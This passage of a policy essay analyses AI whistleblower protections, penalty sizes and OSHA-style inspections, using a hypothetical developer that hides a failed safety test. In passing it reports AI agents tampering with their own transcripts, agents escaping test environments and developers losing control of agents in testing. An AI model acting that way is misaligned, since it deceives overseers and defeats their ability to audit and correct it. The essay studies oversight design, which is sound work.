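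The recommendations aren't binding, and the published list doesn't include paying whistleblowers. Legislators couldn't introduce bills before 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### Federal proposals and a voluntary accord

The main federal proposal to protect employees who report problems is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It has not become law. Bullock and Arnold explain that it would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model. Employers couldn't use contracts to make workers give up these rights.

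The bill would therefore protect Larch's engineer even if she could not show that the weakness could kill 50 people. Like SB 53, it covers reports to officials and managers but not to journalists. It would make reporting less risky, but it offers no reward.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticises the leaked text in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He says the bill would let the federal government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. The government would have to show that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days.

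The draft would also bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin says this would undo most of the flagship laws in California, Illinois and New York. A single national rule could be an improvement if it kept these duties and added real inspection powers, because not every developer is in a state with a strong law. Without equivalent federal duties, the draft would remove several ways to uncover hidden failures.

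The White House currently relies on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors. The accord carries no penalties and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

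Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but checking what the auditor has seen is much harder. Even a voluntary accord could have some legal effect, because a state might be able to sue a company for deceiving consumers if the company lied publicly about keeping its promises. A company that missed the deadline without lying about it would risk only embarrassment.

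### What developers promise their own staff

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy offers staff an anonymous hotline and recognises their right to go to regulators. In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism, in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

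The other developers have published less that is specific to AI. Google's general code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind's staff, prohibits retaliation and tells employees where to report any misconduct. Meta has a similar code. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI stated that employees have whistleblower protections when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. An engineer might worry about a test result like Larch's long before any threat was imminent.

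These policies would help most with the two engineers who kept their result from managers who wanted to hear it, and much less against the vice-president, because the company still runs the reporting channel and investigates itself. SB 53's ban on retaliation is stronger than a company's own promise not to retaliate, because a covered employee can ask a court to enforce it. None of these policies gives whistleblowers a share of a penalty, and a company could hardly pay one without deciding how serious its own failure had been.

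Outsiders could learn more from the results of the policies than from their wording. A developer could publish how many safety concerns its staff raised each year, how long it took to answer them, and how often it changed a decision as a result. A low number of concerns would still be ambiguous, because staff might not use the hotline whether they trust their managers or fear them.

### Are the penalties large enough?

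Larch saves money by disclosing a failure only if the penalty for hiding it, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the cost of disclosure. In the case where twenty employees know about the failure, the chance of detection is 0.47 and disclosure costs $50 million, so the penalty would have to exceed about $107 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

A $1 million fine wouldn't outweigh a $50 million cost even if detection were certain. Larch might have committed three violations by exceeding its own limit, misleading the public about it, and publishing a deficient report, which would bring the maximum to $3 million. To reach $107 million, the attorney general would need to prove more than 100 separate violations, each fined at the maximum. With only three people besides the vice-president aware of the twelfth set, the attorney general would need to prove about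 200. New York's $3 million maximum for later violations changes little.

SB 53's fines would deter a company from concealing a safety failure only when disclosing it would cost little. With a 0.47 probability of detection, a $1 million fine costs Larch $470,000 on average, which is more than a few days of extra paperwork would cost but less than a delayed launch would.

The EU's cap is much more serious for a large company. It is 3% of worldwide turnover, which exceeds $107 million once turnover passes about $3.6 billion. If only Larch's small group knew, the fine would need to be about $200 million, which the cap allows only if turnover is at least about $6.7 billion. The AI Act also requires developers to document their test results and allows fines for giving the Commission misleading information. Leaving out the twelfth set could therefore lead to a fine even if nobody had misused the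 model.

But a developer's losses from delay also tend to grow with its sales. If the probability of detection is 0.47, a fine of 3% of yearly turnover has an expected cost of about 1.4% of turnover, or five days' sales. If disclosure would cost the developer more than that, the EU's fine alone wouldn't make disclosure the cheaper choice. If detection were certain, the expected cost of the fine would rise to about 11 days' sales. A three-month launch delay could easily cost more than either amount, and regulators seldom impose the maximum fine.

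A developer can lose more than the fines. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could cost far more than 3% of turnover. Customers may also leave, and victims may sue. The caps on fines don't limit these losses, but someone has to find the failure first, so a law with small fines can still increase deterrence if it helps employees speak up.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His two claims rest on the state's unfair competition law and the older doctrine of public nuisance, rather than SB 53. OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major developer had identified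 (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI said it had lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, as California courts have sometimes done in consumer cases, the total could reach billions of dollars. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, an amount with no fixed cap.

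OpenAI's own account of its failures has become part of the case against it. OpenAI gave that account to an investigator with subpoena powers, so it may not have done so voluntarily. Other developers may still conclude that keeping a thorough list of incidents is dangerous. SB 53 doesn't reduce penalties for developers that report their own failures, and a regulator that wants developers to keep such lists would need to promise such a reduction.

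The low caps would also weaken any reward scheme that California added to SB 53. The SEC pays whistleblowers only when penalties exceed $1 million, which the penalty for a single SB 53 violation can never do. Even without that threshold, a 30% share would be worth at most $300,000 per violation, while Larch's engineer needs an expected reward of more than $2 million. Under the EU's cap, a developer with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million. A 10% share would be $60 million, and the engineer would report if she thought her chance of collecting it was above about 3%.

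## How does frontier AI differ from workplace safety?

Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from workplaces, where visits chosen at random cut injuries by about 9%. Workplace safety law is also an obvious model for an AI law because it combines written rules, unannounced visits and protection for workers who complain. But frontier developers differ from factories in ways that change how well audits and whistleblower rewards would work.

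### How OSHA works

OSHA enforces a 1970 law that requires employers to follow detailed written standards. Inspectors most often cite employers for failing to protect workers from falls, according to OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*. The ten most frequently cited standards also include those for ladders, scaffolds, respirators and machine guards. Where no standard applies, employers still have a general duty to remove recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure their workers.

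The United States has very few safety inspectors for its number of workplaces. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, counted 1,651 federal and state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. Federal inspectors would need 191 years to visit each workplace they cover once, up from 84 years in 1991. OSHA's page gives less extreme figures of about 1,850 inspectors for more than 8 million worksites, but that is still thousands of sites per inspector.

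Federal and state inspectors made 68,618 visits in fiscal year 2025, according to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. More than half of the federal visits were to construction sites, so inspectors will never visit many offices and shops.

Fines are also low. The maximum in 2026 is $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one, according to OSHA. The average federal fine for a serious violation was $4,678 in 2025. If every workplace were equally likely to be inspected, and every inspection of a workplace with a serious violation led to that average fine, an employer who left the violation in place would expect to pay about $27 a year in fines.

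The 1970 law gives OSHA's inspectors strong powers. They can enter a workplace without delay at reasonable times, examine its equipment and question anyone there in private. In September 1975 an inspector tried to inspect a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had, and the inspector had no warrant, so Barlow refused to let him into the staff area.

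In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that OSHA needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but made the warrant easy to get. OSHA only has to show that it chose the business under reasonable general criteria, not that it suspects a violation. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspector can return unannounced.

The Court made an exception for industries with a long history of close government supervision, such as alcohol and firearms. In 1981 it also allowed mine inspections without a warrant, partly because the mining law required regular visits to every mine. Frontier AI has no such history of supervision, so an American AI law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it provided for warrants or required regular inspections of every developer. An OSHA-type warrant would still be useful at Larch, because an inspector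 could demand its test logs without first suspecting that anything was missing.

### What happens to workers who complain

Section 11(c) of the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act bans employers from punishing workers who complain about health and safety. A worker who is punished anyway has only 30 days to file a complaint, according to OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)*. The limit is mainly meant to keep out stale complaints, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2005), OSHA can extend it if, for example, the employer hid the real reason for a dismissal.

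An investigator then collects the employer's reply, interviews witnesses and reviews documents. If the investigator finds reasonable cause to believe retaliation occurred, the Labor Department's lawyers decide whether to sue on the worker's behalf, as Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* explains. The worker can't sue under section 11(c) herself.

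Few workers win outright. OSHA reached 2,688 decisions under section 11(c) in the 2023 fiscal year:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 12 | 0.4% |
| The parties settled | 675 | 25% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 1,550 | 58% |
| The worker withdrew it | 451 | 17% |

The table doesn't show how well the law compensates people, because settlements can be generous or trivial. The dismissals also don't show that most complaints were unfounded, partly because investigators have sometimes done poor work. An audit of cases up to October 2009 found that about 80% of investigations under three retaliation laws left out at least one essential step, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*.

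OSHA also investigates retaliation under 24 other laws. In 2025 it received 14,125 complaints under all 25 and opened 3,352 cases. The average pending case was 151 days old, down from 187 the year before. But OSHA took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a former employee of the aircraft maker Boeing, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025).

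Section 11(c) would probably not protect Larch's engineer. It covers complaints about dangers to workers, but the weakness in Larch's model endangers people who rely on power stations. Congress has passed separate protections for workers in aviation, nuclear power, food safety and mining, but not in AI.

### Seven differences from a factory

The table gives a judgement on how each difference affects audits and rewards, and which of three other industries offers the closest comparison.

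| Frontier AI | Audits | Rewards | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few unlike companies | Better, because constant inspection is affordable | Worse, because informants are easy to identify | Nuclear power |
| Rare, severe or latent harms | Worse, because results are hard to measure | Worse, because there may be no victim and little penalty | Nuclear power |
| Disputed standards | Worse, because auditors may disagree | Worse, because staff can't tell what qualifies | Aviation |
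| Failures that take expert tests to see | Worse, because experts are scarce | Better, because insiders know what visitors would miss | Finance |
| Models replaced within months | Worse, unless audits are continuous | Worse, if investigations are slow | Finance |
| AI agents doing the research | Better records, but too many to read | Worse, because fewer people know | None is close |
| Employees who own shares | More necessary | Worse, because rewards have to be larger | Finance |

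### A few developers instead of millions of workplaces

There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could inspect them all the time, which would be impractical for factories. Two per cent of America's workplace inspectors, or 33 people, would be enough to put five at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September. Inspectors based at one company could also learn how it works, which matters because Larch's test logs might look nothing like a competitor's. Nuclear power is the best comparison, since it has a few dozen American sites and inspectors who work at them.

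The small number of developers makes it harder to find out whether inspections work. A California study compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 others. If regulators chose three of six AI developers at random for extra audits, there would be a one-in-20 chance that those three improved the most even if the audits had no effect, because there are only 20 ways to choose three from six. Regulators will have to rely on evidence from other industries and on detailed study of individual failures.

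It also makes anonymous reporting difficult. The median organisation in Beri and Baker's sample had about 38,000 employees, but the number who know about a particular problem matters more. At Larch, three people besides the vice-president know. If all six developers refused to hire an engineer, the engineer would also have to leave frontier research, while a carpenter who loses one job can look for work at thousands of other building sites.

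An AI office would receive few reports, so it could read each one properly. Staff who feared that nobody would act on a report might then be more willing to send one.

### Harms that are hard to count

In 2024, 5,070 American workers died from injuries on the job, and employers reported nearly 3.1 million injuries and illnesses. These figures are incomplete, but they help OSHA decide where to send inspectors and judge whether safety is improving. Deaths fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023. OSHA is not responsible for all of that decline, because many jobs moved from factories to offices over the same period.

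An AI regulator may have no comparable figures for the harms that matter most. Suppose each of six developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and audits would halve that chance. The probability of a decade with no catastrophe would be about 55% without audits and 74% with them. A decade with no catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the audits had worked.

Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty, so they count smaller problems, such as failures of backup equipment. An AI regulator could count how often agents leave their test environments or how often safeguards fail in random checks. The developer would have less room to manipulate these figures if the regulator measured them itself.

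Workplaces have latent harms too. The AFL-CIO estimates that diseases caused by work kill 135,000 Americans a year, almost 27 times as many as injuries do. A worker who breathes in a harmful dust may become ill decades later, when it is hard to prove which employer was responsible. The estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that a system built around visible accidents can miss most of the harm.

### Standards that experts still dispute

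American construction rules generally require protection for anyone working six feet or more above a lower level. An inspector can measure the height and check for a guardrail. Larch, by contrast, set its 2% limit itself, and another developer might choose 5% or use easier requests.

Disputed standards weaken audits because a developer can reasonably disagree that what a competent auditor found is a problem. They weaken whistleblower rewards because an employee can't predict whether the regulator will treat what she saw as a violation. A general duty to remove recognised hazards, like the one OSHA enforces, would help only a little, since developers could dispute whether experts recognise a new hazard.

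When a manufacturer proposes an unusual aircraft, the aviation regulator agrees with it in advance on the tests the design has to pass. A regulator could approve Larch's test plan in the same way, and could insist that it include long conversations. Everyone would then know what the report should contain. The comparison isn't perfect, because aviation regulators can draw on a century of crashes to decide what to test.

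Clear rules would also make it possible to protect workers who refuse to break them. American aviation workers can refuse work that they reasonably believe would break safety rules, as Wilson and colleagues describe. If the approved plan called for twelve sets of tests, Larch's engineer could refuse to sign a report that listed only eleven. That refusal might stop the concealment before the model went on sale.

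AI standards will need to change faster than most regulators can write them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body like the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve its standards, but the body could update them as quickly as a private organisation and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. It could also settle some disputes about what a competent audit includes. It would need protection from the influence of AI developers, who employ many of the people qualified to write the standards.

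### Failures that only experts can see

Anyone can see and photograph an unguarded machine, but the weakness in Larch's model has no outward sign, and finding it takes a tester who thinks to try long conversations. Governments have few people with such skills. Wilson and colleagues list this shortage among the reasons developers know so much more than the officials who oversee them.

About 17% of OSHA's federal inspections in 2025 concerned health rather than safety, and these can require instruments and laboratory tests to measure exposure to chemicals. They are a better model for an AI audit than a visual inspection of a building site, although chemists already have agreed methods for measuring most common chemicals.

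Inside information is more useful when outsiders can't see the problem. A worker who reports a missing guardrail saves an inspector only a few minutes, but Larch's engineer could save an auditor months. Accounting fraud is similar, because a bookkeeper with the right ledger may easily spot fraud that investors can't see. This is the strongest argument for paying for reports, as financial regulators do.

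Each insider may know only part of the story. Wilson and colleagues describe several Boeing employees who had each seen safety hazards but didn't know about one another, which made it easier for the company to dismiss them separately. An AI whistleblower office should therefore compare every new report with earlier ones. A minor complaint about missing logs might look more serious next to one about a cancelled test.

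Employees' reports can also support an inspector's legal powers. In the Barlow case, the Supreme Court noted that employees are free to report violations they see at work and that the government may use their evidence. The employer has no right to privacy from its own staff in such matters. An inspector could therefore use a tip to decide which records to name in a warrant.

### Models that last only weeks

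A factory inspector can return after six months and find the same machine, but an AI model may have been replaced by then. If Larch releases nine versions of its model a year, it would release almost four in 151 days, the average age of OSHA's pending retaliation cases. It would release about 35 during an investigation as long as Barnett's.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when one stops being true. An auditor might conclude that Larch's model is safe as long as a particular filter is running. If Larch switched off the filter, customers would know at once that they could no longer rely on the audit.

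They also recommend matching the frequency of checks to how quickly things change. Auditors would periodically examine a company's management and safety culture in depth, do extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically and continuously. Bank supervision works similarly. A bank's investments can change every hour, but supervisors can follow them because the bank has to keep detailed records and report regularly.

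Evidence can disappear faster than models do. In the Barlow case, the government argued that an employer could fix or disguise some violations while the inspector went to get a warrant. The Court answered that a judge could issue the warrant in secret. That may be enough for a blocked fire exit, but someone at Larch could delete a log while the inspector is still at reception. Inspectors of AI developers should probably bring a warrant on the first visit, and the law should require developers to store copies of their logs where their managers can't alter them.

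Short filing limits would also work poorly for AI employees. In a survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". If Larch gradually stopped inviting an engineer to important meetings, she might not notice the pattern until months later, when the 30-day limit could have passed. Wilson and colleagues suggest letting workers take their cases to federal court if the Labor Department hasn't decided within 180 days. This would limit how long workers wait without shortening the time they have to file.

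### When AI agents do the work

Two engineers ran Larch's twelfth set and told their lead the result. If AI agents had designed the test, run it and sent the result straight to the vice-president, she would have been the only person who knew. Only an audit, which has a 0.2 chance of success, could then expose the failure, so the penalty would have to be $250 million. No whistleblower reward could change this, because nobody else would know about the failure to report it.

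Agents could make audits more effective, however, because they can record every step of their work. If complete records raised the auditor's chance of finding the failure to 0.5, a $100 million penalty would be enough even with no witnesses. But the records would have to be accurate, and auditors would have to be able to read them. METR's investigation at OpenAI raised doubts about both, since some agents had tampered with their transcripts and METR had to use other agents to read most of the transcripts.

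None of the other industries faces quite this problem. A nuclear plant's instruments can break, but they don't rewrite their readings to hide what they did. Automated trading is probably the nearest case, because programs place orders that no person reviews and regulators depend on electronic records. For AI, the law should require a named person to review each important safety result. That would keep at least one potential witness and make it harder for managers to claim that nobody had noticed.

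### Employees who own part of the company

A machine operator who reports a missing guard may save her own fingers. Larch's engineer faces roughly the same danger from the model as everyone else, but has much more to lose than they do by reporting it. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares at risk when he refused to sign the company's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

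Even at the SEC's top rate of 30%, a whistleblower would receive only $300,000 from SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, about 15% of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. The next table shows how large the fine would have to be for the expected reward to reach $2 million.

| Chance that the authority collects | Fine needed with a 30% share | Fine needed with a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.7 million | $20 million |
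| 50% | $13.3 million | $40 million |
| 10% | $66.7 million | $200 million |

The comparison is imperfect because Kokotajlo risked his shares by refusing to promise silence, rather than by reporting a particular failure. OpenAI also dropped the threat, so an employee in his position today might expect to lose less. But even a 50% chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $1 million, more than three times the largest possible reward.

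He also acted without any prospect of payment, so the calculation can't show how many more people a larger sum would persuade.

Owning shares can discourage an employee from reporting a safety failure even if the company never takes the shares away. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of Larch's shares. If news of the concealment cut their value by 6%, she would lose $300,000, as much as the reward. But if she expected the failure to cause a disaster that would ruin the company, her shares would give her a reason to warn managers early. Owning shares is therefore most likely to keep employees quiet about failures they expect to stay hidden.

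Finance is the closest comparison because its employees, like those at frontier AI companies, can have a lot of money tied up in their firms. The SEC's whistleblower scheme can attract them because it pays a share of the financial penalties, which sometimes reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Fixed awards from a public fund

A fund could instead pay a fixed amount for information about a serious hidden failure, regardless of the eventual fine. If the award is $3 million and Larch's engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that the regulator will confirm her report, her expected reward is $2.4 million, which is more than the $2 million she needs.

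The whistleblower could receive the award as soon as an expert had repeated the test, even if no law had been broken. She would also gain nothing by waiting for the fine to grow. Ten such awards a year would cost $30 million, or $5 million for each of six developers if an industry levy paid for them. For comparison, Congress gave OSHA $22.5 million for its entire whistleblower programme in 2026.

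If a fixed award were larger than the fine, a company and an employee could again profit from an arranged report. With a $1 million fine and a $3 million award, Larch and its engineer would together gain $2 million. They wouldn't do this with the twelfth set, because disclosing it would cost Larch $50 million, but they might with a failure that cost little to repair. The fund could prevent this by making the developer repay the award whenever it had concealed the failure. Larch would then pay $4 million in total, so together they would lose $1 million.

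Deciding which failures count as serious would be harder. The regulator could publish a scale of rewards in advance, with perhaps $100,000 for an unreported breach of a safety limit and $3 million for a failure that could kill many people. If the reward fund were short of money, its managers would be tempted to put every report in the lowest class, so an independent panel should classify the reports.

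A single payment of $3 million would also be far more than a junior engineer needs if she would lose $200,000, and far too little for a colleague who would lose $10 million. The fund could instead replace what each whistleblower lost, up to some limit. But valuing shares in a private company and a damaged career could take years, so a quick fixed payment followed by a top-up would probably work better.

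Some of the loss is cheaper to prevent than to repay. A law that stopped companies from cancelling shares staff had already earned would cost the public almost nothing, and would have removed the threat Kokotajlo faced. A fund would still be useful, because the law wouldn't protect shares an employee had yet to earn when the company fired her.

The percentage that Beri and Baker recommend is reasonable where fines are large, as they can be in the European Union. In California, a fixed award seems better unless legislators raise the cap on fines. There is less evidence for fixed awards, though, because the American schemes researchers have studied most closely pay a share of the money recovered.

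### The case for keeping the workplace model

AI regulators can still learn a lot from workplace safety, where the experimental evidence that inspections prevent serious harm is stronger than in any other industry. OSHA's inspectors also have the right to enter a company and question its staff in private. These powers would be as useful at Larch as they are in a sawmill, but SB 53 doesn't give them to anyone.

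OSHA also responds quickly to complaints about hazards, though its retaliation cases are slow. It handled 30,887 complaints in 2025, and in 99% of cases it either inspected the workplace within five working days or began an inquiry within one. An AI regulator that matched this speed could examine a reported failure before Larch released its next version. A fast inspection might matter more than a distant chance of payment to an employee who mainly wants the danger fixed.

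The workplace model also suggests a compromise between federal and state AI laws. Twenty-two states run their own safety programmes for both private and public employers, which must be at least as effective as the federal one. A federal AI law could likewise set minimum duties and let California or New York demand more. Dealing with several regulators would still burden developers, but companies that operate across America already manage this for workplace safety.

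OSHA's weaknesses also offer lessons for AI oversight. Its staff for retaliation cases fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey, while new cases increased. ISHN's *Trump administration again proposes deep OSHA budget cuts* reports that the government's 2027 budget request would reduce federal inspections to 22,040, 27% fewer than in 2025. Congress largely rejected similar cuts the year before.

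The same request would let employers respond to some complaints before an inspector visits. This may be efficient for a broken ladder, which the employer can replace. But at Larch, the vice-president would learn that someone had talked and have time to delete the twelfth set.
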